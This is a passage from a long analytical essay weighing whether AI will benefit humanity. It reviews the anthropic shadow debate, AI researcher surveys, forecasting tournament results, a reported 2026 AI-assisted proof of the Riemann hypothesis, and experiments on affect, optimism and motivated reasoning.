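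Narayanan and Kapoor draw a more reassuring lesson from the same history. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI is a "normal technology", comparable to electricity or the internet rather than a new species. They think society will take decades to absorb it. Factory owners gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until they rearranged their factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. For nearly forty years after Thomas Edison's first power station, electricity hardly showed up in productivity statistics.

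They see early signs of the same delay with AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. People use AI far more now, so those numbers describe the start of adoption, but the broader argument doesn't depend on them. Even if AI improves very quickly, hospitals, courts and companies still have to learn how to use it safely, and they can correct mistakes along the way.

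Slow adoption gives people time to respond, but it doesn't ensure that they will. Farming spread over thousands of years and still seems to have damaged the health of early farmers. Industrialisation took decades, and many British cities remained deadly for most of that time. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves expect AI to have some of the same downsides as earlier technologies, such as inequality. If they are right about AI, a sudden catastrophe is less likely, but a generation or two of workers could still lose out.

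### What the record cannot show

No other technology has clearly changed the world as much as agriculture and industrial power. Even if both were net positive, the earlier rules for turning such counts into probabilities show that two successes would be weak evidence about a third technology. Adding printing, electricity and vaccines would enlarge the sample, but those technologies changed much less.

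Better wage data would help, but it wouldn't show what would have happened in England without industrialisation. The population roughly doubled between 1801 and 1851, and the country spent years at war with France. Optimistic historians argue that wages would have fallen under that pressure without new industry, so even a small rise in wages could mean that industry had a large benefit. Pessimists answer that industry itself encouraged some of the population growth.

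The historical record is also hard to extrapolate from because people often prevented or reduced the harm. British cities became safer partly because reformers fought for sewers and clean water, and the ozone layer is recovering because governments restricted CFCs. Optimists who cite such cases as evidence that warnings about technology are overblown overlook how the warnings helped produce these outcomes. The record shows how technologies turned out when people worried about them, so it may be a poor guide to how the next one will turn out if people stop worrying.

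In a 1955 essay on whether humanity could survive technology, the mathematician John von Neumann took some hope from the past, writing that our species seems to have a "congenital ability to come through, after varying amounts of trouble". Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, agrees that people have handled the problems caused by technology surprisingly well, but doubts that this will continue if AI makes new ones appear faster. Nielsen's main concern is that technology gives individuals and small groups ever more power to do damage. A single attacker today might kill dozens of people. If someone discovers a cheap and easy way to make a devastating pandemic, society may not have decades to respond, as it did with leaded petrol.

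### Survivors always find a clean record

A perfect record of avoiding catastrophe may be less reassuring than it looks. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 planets, and the civilisation on each planet is about to build the same kind of machine. The machine has a 1% chance of destroying each civilisation in the safe group and a 90% chance in the dangerous group. About 990 civilisations survive in the safe group and about 100 in the dangerous one. Historians among the survivors in both groups can truthfully write that no machine has ever destroyed their civilisation. This is the observation selection effect that complicated the argument about colliders.

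Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this bias makes people underestimate the risk of catastrophes. Their simplest model has a single period in which a supervolcano erupts with probability P. If it does, humans survive with probability Q. Given that humans are here to ask, the probability that there was an eruption is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If the chance of an eruption (P) is 50% and the chance of humanity surviving one (Q) is 10%, survivors would have a 0.05/0.55, or about 9%, chance of finding an eruption in their past. The true chance is 5.5 times higher, and this ratio grows without limit as the event becomes deadlier. "Anthropic Shadow" concludes that the historical record should give us no confidence about events that would certainly kill everyone.

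Some researchers argue that the historical record understates the risk of disasters that would have left no one to observe them. They apply this argument mainly to natural dangers such as asteroids and exploding stars. Nobody could find a recent crater from an asteroid 100 km wide, because such an impact would have left nobody to look for it. Astronomers can partly avoid this problem by searching for asteroids directly instead of counting craters.

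### Is the anthropic shadow real?

The example with the planets also suggests that having survived is evidence of safety. Every survivor has a clean record, but survival is much more common where the risk is low. Suppose a historian doesn't know which group their planet belongs to. Before anyone built the machine, the chance that the planet was in the safe group was 50%. Now 990 of the 1,090 surviving civilisations are in that group, so the chance is about 91%.

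Thomas (2024) develops this reply in detail in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. He argues that the figure of 5.5 is the wrong one for survivors who know the record and want to estimate the risk, because it describes the record they would expect to find if they already knew the true risk.

Suppose geologists find one eruption in the last 11 periods, and humans have a 10% chance of surviving each eruption. We want to compare a risk of 1/11 per period, which matches the record, with a risk of 1/2, which is 5.5 times higher. The chance of getting exactly one eruption and surviving it is

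11 × P × (1 − P)¹⁰ × 0.1

This is about 3.9% if P is 1/11 and 0.054% if P is 1/2, so the evidence favours the lower risk by about 72 to 1. The 0.1 chance of surviving the eruption appears in both calculations, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

The shadow argument takes survival for granted, so it uses only part of this evidence. Given survival, finding just one eruption favours the higher risk by about 3.9 to 1, because survivors of a dangerous world tend to have had unusually few eruptions. But surviving all 11 periods is about 281 times as likely if the risk is 1/11 as it is under the higher risk. Dividing 281 by 3.9 gives 72 again.

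Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies the Earth's geology. The Martian would exist whether or not a volcano had wiped out life here, so there is no selection effect to correct for, and the ordinary estimate is right. A human with the same evidence should reach the same estimate, since it would be odd if the two had to disagree only because one of them lives here.

*Against Anthropic Shadow* (Crisford, 2022) uses a game of Russian roulette to test the idea that survival is uninformative about risk. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other fires once in 1,000. You pick one at random, pull the trigger and survive. If you have to play again, you should keep the same gun, since it is almost certainly the safer one. Always keeping the gun gives you about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, while always switching gives you about a 0.1% chance. Someone who thinks survival is uninformative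 has no reason to prefer keeping the gun.

Crisford finds that a version of the anthropic shadow can still arise under special assumptions, namely that there are many inhabited planets and that we treat ourselves as a random sample only of observers at the same stage of their planet's history. It is hard to say what the "same stage" would mean for aliens, or why we should leave out everyone else. In the discussion of *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Rose, 2024), a forum post about Thomas's paper, Lukas Finnveden worked through a case with two planets where the risk was equally likely to be high or low at the start. For someone who had survived one period, the chance that the risk was high fell from 50% to about 38.5% on one theory of how to reason about our own existence, and to 35.7% on another. On both theories, survival is evidence that the risk is low.

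Some researchers still accept the anthropic shadow. Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, estimates that it shortens the time Earth is likely to remain habitable by a factor of 10 to 100 in most plausible cases, which still leaves millions of years. Turchin worries more that a natural catastrophe may be overdue and that a small human action could set it off.

Thomas is right to count survival as evidence, but this helps much more with natural risks than with new technologies.­

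Humans have survived for about 200,000 years. According to Thomas, that record is roughly a million times more likely if the natural extinction risk is 1 in 100 million per year than if it is about 1 in 14,000. The record for nuclear weapons covers only the 81 years since 1945. The chance of avoiding nuclear war for that long would be 44% if the risk were 1% per year and 92% if it were 0.1%. The record is therefore only about twice as likely under the lower risk, and a technology that nobody has built yet has no survival record at all.

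## What experts and forecasters believe, and how accurate they have been

We can ask experts about a technology before anyone has built it. Thousands of researchers and forecasters have given their opinions on advanced AI, and some have also made short-term forecasts that we can now check. Their opinions are good evidence if they know something the rest of us don't, or if they have been right about similar questions before.

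### What AI researchers expect

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. It appeared in a journal in October 2025. Respondents had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity. These ranged from "extremely good", such as rapid growth in human flourishing, to "extremely bad", such as human extinction.

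Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. But 48% of these optimists gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, and 59% of the pessimists gave an extremely good one at least a 5% chance. About a third of all respondents (68% × 48%) therefore thought AI would probably turn out well but also saw at least a 5% chance of something as bad as extinction.

The 68% figure doesn't measure how many researchers think AI will be net positive in expectation. The median probabilities were 10% for an extremely good outcome, such as rapid flourishing, and 5% for an extremely bad one, such as extinction. For someone who gave exactly those answers, and ignoring the three milder outcomes, AI has a positive expected value only if extinction is less than twice as bad as rapid flourishing is good. Grace and colleagues didn't ask respondents to make that comparison. They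 did ask what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, and 35% chose a slower pace, 27% the current one and 39% a faster one.

The research group AI Impacts has run this survey four times. The median chance of an extremely good outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022 and 2023, while the median for an extremely bad one stayed at 5%. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods lists the 2024 results as "coming soon", but the group doesn't seem to have published them yet.

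### Wording and sampling

Each respondent also got one of three more direct questions about extinction. On one, 47% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The figure was 51% for the question limited to cases where humans cannot control advanced AI. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. Different people answered each question and the gap is small enough to be chance, but the results give little reason to think that respondents had worked out firm probabilities.

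Wording made a much bigger difference to forecasts of timing. Combining the answers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do all *tasks* by 2047. For all *occupations*, the date was 2116, even though an occupation is little more than a collection of tasks. Some respondents gave the probability of a milestone by certain years, and others gave the year by which the milestone would reach a certain probability. For machines that can do all tasks, the first method put the 50% point 34 years away and the second 17 years away.

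People with less relevant training may be even more sensitive to wording. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI almost a million times lower when researchers first showed them the odds of some rare events. AI researchers are more used to numbers, but some of those who wrote 5% may have meant "unlikely" rather than 1 in 20.

Critics of the survey also object that only 15% of the roughly 20,000 researchers contacted took part, and that the rest might have answered differently. To limit this problem, AI Impacts paid respondents and sent an invitation that didn't mention risk. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so not many can have quit when they saw the word "extinction". Researchers who said they had given little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same median estimate,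 5%, as everyone else.

This is good evidence that the 5% figure isn't due to a higher response rate among people who were already alarmed. It is also a reason not to rely on the figure, because it means that people who had hardly thought about the question gave much the same answer as those who had.

### Panels, summits and the public

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer project that follows the same people over time. Its panel consists of 339 prominent computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people working in the AI industry. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, puts the same questions to members of the public and to *superforecasters*, who have a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments.

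In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what overall effect AI would have on the United States over the next 20 years. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 57.5% of experts, 69.8% of superforecasters and 42.0% of the public predicted a somewhat or very positive effect. Experts may be more positive than the public because they know more or because they have more to gain, and these percentages can't show which.

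This question covers only one population and period, so it leaves out other countries and later generations. It also counts everyone who expects a positive effect the same way, whether or not they see a small chance of catastrophe. Many of the optimists must expect serious losses too, since 68.4% of experts thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, while 72.7% thought it would make people better at solving problems.

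In 2025 the institute asked the experts on this panel what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that AI progress had been "rapid". The average answer was 23%, which Murphy and colleagues first presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But someone could be almost certain that progress won't be rapid and still expect 23% of the panel to call it that. The institute corrected its description after readers pointed out the difference.

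Estimates of the worst outcomes depend heavily on who is asked. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk asked attendees for the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, from any cause. The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25% and a range of 5% to 95%. Researchers' answers to a similar question about AI in *Thousands of AI Authors* averaged 16.2%. The audience at a public event gave an average of 50.5% on a version of that question, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). People who attend such events are likely to be worried already, so the figures from the two events are weak evidence of what experts in general think.

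### A tournament about extinction

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is the most thorough attempt to find out whether informed people can agree about these risks. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. Participants made forecasts, explained their reasoning and tried to persuade each other, and they could earn money for being accurate and persuasive.

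The table shows each group's median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, as Grace and colleagues report it. The intervals show how uncertain each median is, given each group's small size.

| Group | Median | 95% interval for the median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10% to 0.75% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1.00% to 4.03% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49% to 10.00% |
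| General existential risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9% to 14.0% |

The AI experts' median is about eight times the superforecasters', though the two intervals overlap slightly. Estimates varied even more within each group. A quarter of AI experts put the risk at 12% or higher, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or lower. Three-quarters of superforecasters put it at 1% or lower.

Months of discussion did little to close these gaps. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the organisers' conclusion that "few minds were changed", even among the most active participants. After reading the forecasters' written explanations, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the forecasters had no special evidence or models. One forecaster suggested that AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster, and another that AI might look for resources in space and leave us alone. Both are possible,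 but neither is a reason to choose 3% over 0.38%.

### How the short-run forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the forecasts. Both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. The table shows the average probability each group gave to what happened on three standard tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for gifted school students.

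| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four results in the table weren't independent, because language models improved faster than expected and this affected all of them. The forecasters' errors are therefore closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones, and multiplying their probabilities together exaggerates how wrong they were. Doing so gives a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four results would happen for the superforecasters, and about 1 in 500 for the experts.

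Forecasters made the opposite mistake about green technology, expecting more progress than occurred. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. A general tendency to expect too much or too little from new technology can't explain both mistakes.

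Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. Individual forecasters were less accurate than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow trends or unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the median was still no more accurate than extending the trend.

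An older study also suggests that steady trends make technology easier to forecast. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright reported in 2002 that reviewers judged about 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications correct, but fewer than half of those in other fields. He credited the success in computing largely to long, steady exponential improvement.

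These records mostly concern what technology would be able to do, how much it would cost and how widely people would use it. None of the 38 questions was about whether a technology would leave people better off, so even a perfect score would have been weak evidence that someone can judge this.

The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 short-run questions and their estimates of any of the long-run risks, although the tournament's organisers had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose long-run forecasts to trust. The most accurate quarter of participants held no distinctive view about extinction.

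### A forecast about mathematics

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven famous unsolved problems. In August and September 2025, the expert panel estimated the chance that AI would solve one of them or substantially help to solve one. The median expert's estimates were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) report. Superforecasters and the public gave similar estimates.

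Many of those who gave low probabilities relied on the historical rate of solutions. Mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. At that rate, the chance that anyone at all would solve another by the end of 2030 was about 19%, close to the panel's estimate for AI. Those who gave high probabilities mostly ignored that rate or argued that AI had made it irrelevant. They pointed to AI's rapid progress in mathematics and to a claim by the head of Google DeepMind that his company was close to solving one of the problems.

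On 20 November 2026, about 14 months after the survey, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and the most famous of the seven problems. He found it with Claude, an AI model made by his employer, Anthropic. Independent mathematicians used several computer programs to confirm the next day that every step was valid, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). In September, OpenAI had announced a solution to another of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, which the Clay Institute called "apparently" settled.

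The panel's 2027 forecast will nevertheless almost certainly count as correct, because a solution is very unlikely to be officially recognised by then. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute recognises the solution, at least two years after publication. He therefore put the chance at only 2% for 2027, but at 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. The Riemann hypothesis is now proved, but MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems* still listed it as "active" at the Clay Institute in late November. To count by the end of 2030, the proof must appear in a qualifying publication by the end of 2028. The institute took more than seven years to recognise the only solution it has rewarded so far.

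On the question most people care about, whether AI could soon do this kind of mathematics, both the panel and other forecasters underestimated AI. On Metaculus, a public prediction site, 17 forecasters answering *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) gave a median date of December 2035, although this question set a stricter standard, that an AI solve one of the problems without human help. Yudkowsky, quoted by Zvi (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, noted that a week before a proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared, forecasters still expected one around 2035.

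One surprise is weak evidence about calibration, but this one fits a pattern. The researchers surveyed in 2023 expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it solved a long-standing mathematical problem. In spring 2026, the median expert on the panel expected that by the end of the year the best AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. One model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

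We should therefore expect the panel's forecasts of what AI can do to be too low, and give more weight to the members who expected faster progress. A quarter of experts gave AI at least a 50% chance of success by 2030, and another quarter gave it 10% or less. If the Clay Institute accepts a solution by then, that will be evidence for the first group over the second by a factor of at least five. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the panel's experts and superforecasters both became more likely to expect AI to matter as much as electricity or even agriculture.

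The failed forecasts don't show whether AI will be net positive. A machine that solves problems much sooner than expected could find cures sooner, but it could also become dangerous before anyone has learned to control it. Yudkowsky took the proof as a warning for that reason, though an optimist could take it as a sign that the benefits are close.

### Why scores reveal little about rare disasters

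Tournaments measure accuracy with scoring rules. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster's score is the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened, so a perfect forecast scores zero and all others score less. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.1% and doesn't happen. Someone who said 0.1% scores −0.001, and someone who said 1% scores −0.010, so exaggerating the risk tenfold lowers the score by only 0.009 points. On an ordinary question, a forecaster who says 70% scores −0.36 if the event happens and −1.20 if it doesn't, so luck on one such question can change their score far more than that exaggeration does.

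Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show how hard it is to detect this kind of exaggeration. Two forecasters, F and G, forecast different sets of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both know every true probability. F always reports it, and so does G, except that G never goes below 1%. F is the better forecaster, but for a 95% chance that F has the better score, Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts. With the Brier score, which uses the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, they would need about a trillion. (Worked out exactly, the same assumptions give about two billion for the logarithmic rule, which makes the point stronger.)

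These numbers are so large partly because F and G answer different questions, so one of them may simply get luckier events. If they answer the same questions, their scores differ only when the true probability is below 1%. F then gains an average of about 0.000025 points per question, and the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 0.005. A 95% chance of F coming out ahead requires an average lead of 1.645 standard errors, so the number of questions needed is about

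(1.645 × 0.005 / 0.000025)² ≈ 108,000

Only about 1,100 of these would have a true probability below 1%, so a tournament limited to such rare events could distinguish F from G with about that many questions.

Larger exaggerations are easier to detect by checking calibration directly. If someone has given a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none has happened, the rule of three used for drug trials suggests that their forecasts were too high. This check can show whether someone exaggerates rare risks in general, but few forecasters have made enough such forecasts.

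It is much harder to know whether skill at forecasting other rare events carries over to extinction. A forecaster might be well calibrated on military coups and volcanic eruptions and still be wrong about AI by a factor of a hundred, in either direction. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. The election record would not make that prediction credible. Long-run forecasts also take decades to check, and no one would survive to score a correct forecast of extinction. To avoid the delay, the tournament's organisers rewarded participants for predicting what other forecasters would say, but this brings people closer to the truth only if the others have good evidence.

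Under the logarithmic rule, forecasters who are unsure of a probability get the best expected score by reporting the average of their range. Someone who finds 1% and one in a million equally plausible should report about 0.5%, which would be their best estimate even if nobody scored it. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far when they also argue that the rule pushes estimates up. They reason that a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens gets an infinite penalty, so an unsure forecaster has reason to report the top of their range.

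### What agreement and disagreement justify

Combining many opinions works best when people make different mistakes, because the mistakes then partly cancel out. Suppose n forecasters have errors of the same typical size, and the correlation between any two of their errors is r. The typical error of their average, as a fraction of one person's, is

√(r + (1 − r)/n)

If a hundred forecasters make unrelated mistakes, their average has a tenth of a single forecaster's error. If the correlation between their mistakes is 0.5, the average has 71% of that error, and asking another thousand people would barely help. Averaging improved the tournament's forecasts a lot overall, so many of the forecasters' mistakes must have been at least partly independent. But most of them underestimated AI, and averaging can't remove a mistake that nearly everyone makes.

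The 68% of researchers who think good outcomes are more likely than bad ones read the same papers, use the same systems and have no past case of superhuman AI to learn from, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The same is true of the summit attendees' median of 25%. Agreement would be stronger evidence if people had reached it from different information, or if the same people had agreed about similar questions before and been right.

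On the panel's questions about quantities, Murphy and colleagues found that differences between experts' forecasts account for 51% of the total variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the other 49%. So even if we knew which expert to trust, about half of the variation would remain on average, because that expert is unsure too.

Participants in the tournament mostly didn't move closer together after sharing what they knew, as they should have if they disagreed because they knew different things. A follow-up study, which Narayanan and Kapoor mention, traced many of the disagreements to fundamental differences in worldview that go beyond AI. This is what we would expect if people start with different priors and there is little evidence to change their minds.

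An outsider could average the two groups' medians, 3% for AI experts and 0.38% for superforecasters, to get about 1.7%. This is below the break-even chance of catastrophe in the earlier example, about 4.8%, so the technology would be worth having. It would not be worth having if the risk were 12%, the figure that a quarter of AI experts met or exceeded. The tournament's accuracy results give us no good reason to ignore those experts, or the quarter who put the risk at 0.25% or less.

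When experts disagree, some may still have better grounds for their views than others. The physicists who worried about igniting the atmosphere settled the matter with a calculation that others could check. Someone with an argument as strong as theirs could reasonably hold a firm view that most experts reject. People who are confident about AI would need such an argument, whichever side they are on. Yudkowsky and Soares have to explain why most superforecasters put the risk of extinction at 1% or less after months of discussion, and people who consider the danger negligible have to explain why 58% of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

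The surveys are most useful for checking claims about what experts believe. The researcher who led AI Impacts' survey writes that people have often assumed that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction. The results show that this is false, even if the probabilities are inaccurate. They also refute the claim that AI researchers as a group expect disaster.

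## Experiments on optimism and motivated reasoning

Experts with the same evidence can reach different views because of what they hope, fear or stand to gain. *Motivated reasoning* is reasoning influenced by what the reasoner wants to be true. It can affect conclusions more when evidence is thin, as it is for a technology without precedent. We can't measure how much it distorts forecasts about such a technology, because nobody knows the right answer. Psychologists have instead looked for it and related biases in experiments where they control what people know and stand to gain.

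### Letting benefits stand in for safety

A technology's benefits and its risks are separate questions, but people tend to think that very useful technologies are also safe. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) proposed that people judge both benefits and risks by their overall good or bad feeling about a technology.

In one experiment, 213 students at the University of Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. Each student then read a short passage about each technology and rated it again. Each group's passages covered only risks or only benefits, and described them as either high or low. Students who read that nuclear power has a good safety record lowered their average rating of its risk from 7.48 to 6.61. They also raised their average rating of its benefits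 from 5.25 to 6.02, although the passage hadn't covered benefits. That rise was about 0.45 times the standard deviation of the students' individual changes.

Averaged over students, the two ratings moved in opposite directions for most passages, with a correlation of −0.75. Individual students were much less consistent. The passages moved the rating they targeted in the intended direction only half the time. In those cases, the other rating moved as predicted 45% of the time, stayed the same 31% and moved against the prediction 23%.

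In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (2022), Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. They published their plan before collecting data. Reading about high benefits lowered the average risk rating by 0.62 points. Reading about high risks lowered the benefit rating by 1.01 points, and reading about low risks raised it by 0.74. But reading about low benefits didn't make a technology seem riskier.

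The link therefore looks real in three of the four cases, but its cause is less certain. Finucane and colleagues also had 54 Australian students rate 23 technologies and activities, and gave some students only about five seconds for each. Time pressure should make people rely more on feelings. The average correlation between risk and benefit was stronger under time pressure (−0.45, compared with −0.33 without it), but a difference that size could easily be chance. Efendic and colleagues point out that people may simply take "risky" to mean "bad".

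Whatever the cause, the link can make people count the same news twice. In the earlier example with outcomes worth +10 and −200, a 5% chance of catastrophe gave an expected value of −0.5. Suppose someone who accepts those figures learns of a new use that raises the benefits to +12. The expected value should rise to +1.4. If the good news also leads them to lower the chance of catastrophe to 4%, it rises to about +3.5. More than half of the increase from −0.5 then comes from lowering the risk estimate, even though they learned nothing that supports doing so.

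### The technology effect

In *The Technology Effect*, Clark, Robert and Hampton (2016) tested whether the mere presence of technology makes people too optimistic. In one experiment, 63 students decided six times how to divide an imaginary $100,000 between a deposit paying 5% and a stock with an expected return of 6.5%. The stated odds were the same for every stock, but half the stocks were from technology industries such as nanotechnology and half from others such as restaurants. On average, students put 43.2% of the money into the stock when it was a technology stock and 38.7% when it was not.

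Most of the gap between technology stocks and the others came from students who saw graphs of rising past prices. They put 46.1% into technology stocks and 38.4% into the others, compared with 40.5% and 38.9% for students who saw flat graphs. When another 84 students divided money among five stocks of each kind, they gave technology 60%, 0.5 standard deviations above an even split.

The effect may be strongest for unfamiliar technologies. In another experiment, 143 students decided how much of a rare metal to claim from a shared supply that might grow. They claimed an average of 20.1 units when growth depended on swarm robotics, which few of them knew about, compared with 16.7 when it depended on solar power and 17.3 when it depended on chance. The gap between robotics and solar power is weak evidence, since a gap at least that large would appear about 10% of the time even if there were no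 real difference. The groups differed more clearly in their response to the stated chance of growth. Raising it from 20% to 50% increased the robotics group's claims by about 11 units but hardly changed the other groups' claims.

Clark and colleagues measured whether people expect technology to succeed, not whether they expect it to do good. Someone who fears AI will become powerful enough to kill everyone also expects it to work. The technology effect could therefore inflate estimates of both benefits and dangers. The effect also doesn't hold for all real forecasts, since forecasters in the extinction tournament expected too much from green technology but too little from AI.

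### Learning from good and bad news

In 2011 the neuroscientist Tali Sharot and colleagues proposed that people stay optimistic because they learn more from good news than from bad. Participants in their task estimate their own chance of suffering each of 80 misfortunes, such as robbery or serious illness. They then see how common each misfortune is among people like them, and estimate their own chance again. Learning that the average is 30% is good news for someone who said 40% and bad news for someone who said 20%. The 19 participants in the original experiment changed their estimates more, on average, after good news than after bad.

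Shah, Harris and colleagues (2016), in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating*, argued that this task can produce the pattern even if nobody is biased. Suppose a careful driver thinks their odds of an accident are half the average person's. If they believe the average risk is 50%, they should estimate their own at 33%. On learning that the average is really 30%, they should lower their estimate to 18%, a drop of about 16 percentage points. If they had believed the average was 10%, they would have started at 5% and should raise their estimate to 18%, an increase of about 12 points. In both cases, they reason correctly and their belief about the average changes by 20 points, but their own estimate moves further after good news. For someone who thinks their odds are twice the average, the pattern reverses, with a drop of about 21 points after good news and a rise of 28 after bad news.

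When Shah and colleagues compared people's answers with those of an ideal Bayesian in five experiments, they found no evidence of optimistic updating.

In *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, Garrett and Sharot (2017) replied with data from 32 people who estimated both their own risks and the average person's. The ratio of the two odds averaged 1.12, close enough to 1 that the careful driver's pattern shouldn't appear. They also fell short of ideal Bayesian updating by about 0.45 standard deviations more after bad news than after good news.

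But Garrett and Sharot also showed that the task can easily make people look optimistic when they aren't. They simulated 1,000 experiments in which imaginary participants guessed and updated at random. With one of their critics' lists of misfortunes, the participants looked optimistic in every experiment. Most misfortunes on the list were rare, so random guesses were usually too high and had more room to fall than to rise. With a balanced list, a significant difference appeared only 5% of the time, as expected by chance.

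The dispute has continued. *Valence-Dependent Belief Updating* reports optimistic updating in real participants but not in simulated Bayesian ones. *A descriptive Bayesian account of optimism in belief revision* finds that people often update too little. In 2022 Burton and colleagues reported a similar imbalance for neutral events. People have nothing to be optimistic about in those cases, so the result would suggest a flaw in the method. A later paper, *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, failed to replicate it.

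People probably have some bias about their own futures, but its measured size depends heavily on the method, and it may not extend to beliefs about society. Garrett and Sharot found in *How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias for Estimating Self-Risk* (2014) that people's prior beliefs could explain their uneven updating about risks to the population. Whether a technology will benefit humanity is also a question about a population, so these experiments only weakly support the claim that people are naturally too optimistic about technology.

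### Taking sides at random

A small personal stake can distort judgments about other people's affairs. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), the economists Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave 94 pairs of students the materials from a Texas court case in which an injured motorcyclist was suing a driver for $100,000. The students in each pair were randomly assigned to opposite sides of the case. Before negotiating a settlement, each student predicted how much a real judge had awarded, and could earn a small bonus for accuracy.

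When students learned their sides before reading the materials, those on the motorcyclist's side predicted an award $18,555 higher, on average, than their opponents did. The gap was $6,936 when they read the materials first. Pairs who knew their sides from the start failed to settle 28% of the time, compared with 6% for the others, even though delay cost both students money.

Students on both sides had read the same pages and been assigned their sides at random, so differences in knowledge or prior opinion can't explain these results. They also had little to gain from fooling themselves, since an accurate prediction earned them money. The timing suggests that having a stake affected how they read the evidence. People who join an AI company or a group that campaigns against AI before studying the arguments are in a similar position to the students who knew their sides before they read the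 evidence.

### Reasons to expect too much pessimism

Bad news often affects people's judgments more than good news does. In the replication by Efendic and colleagues, reading about high risks changed ratings of benefits more than reading about high benefits changed ratings of risks. Bad news also attracts more attention. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (2023), by Claire Robertson and colleagues, analysed about 105,000 versions of stories and 5.7 million clicks from experiments in which the website Upworthy randomly assigned visitors different headlines for the same story. For a headline of average length, each extra negative word raised the share of people who clicked by 2.3%. The effect is small, and clicking on a story doesn't mean believing it. But editors who want clicks have a reason to publish more about a technology's failures than about its ordinary successes.

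People also tend to prefer what they already have, which psychologists call *status quo bias*. In an experiment with 218 students, the economist Jack Knetsch gave some a coffee mug and others a chocolate bar, then let them swap. About 89% of those with mugs and 90% of those with chocolate kept what they had. Among students who instead chose between the two at the start, 56% took the mug. Most students can't have already strongly preferred whichever object they happened to get, so owning it must have made the difference.

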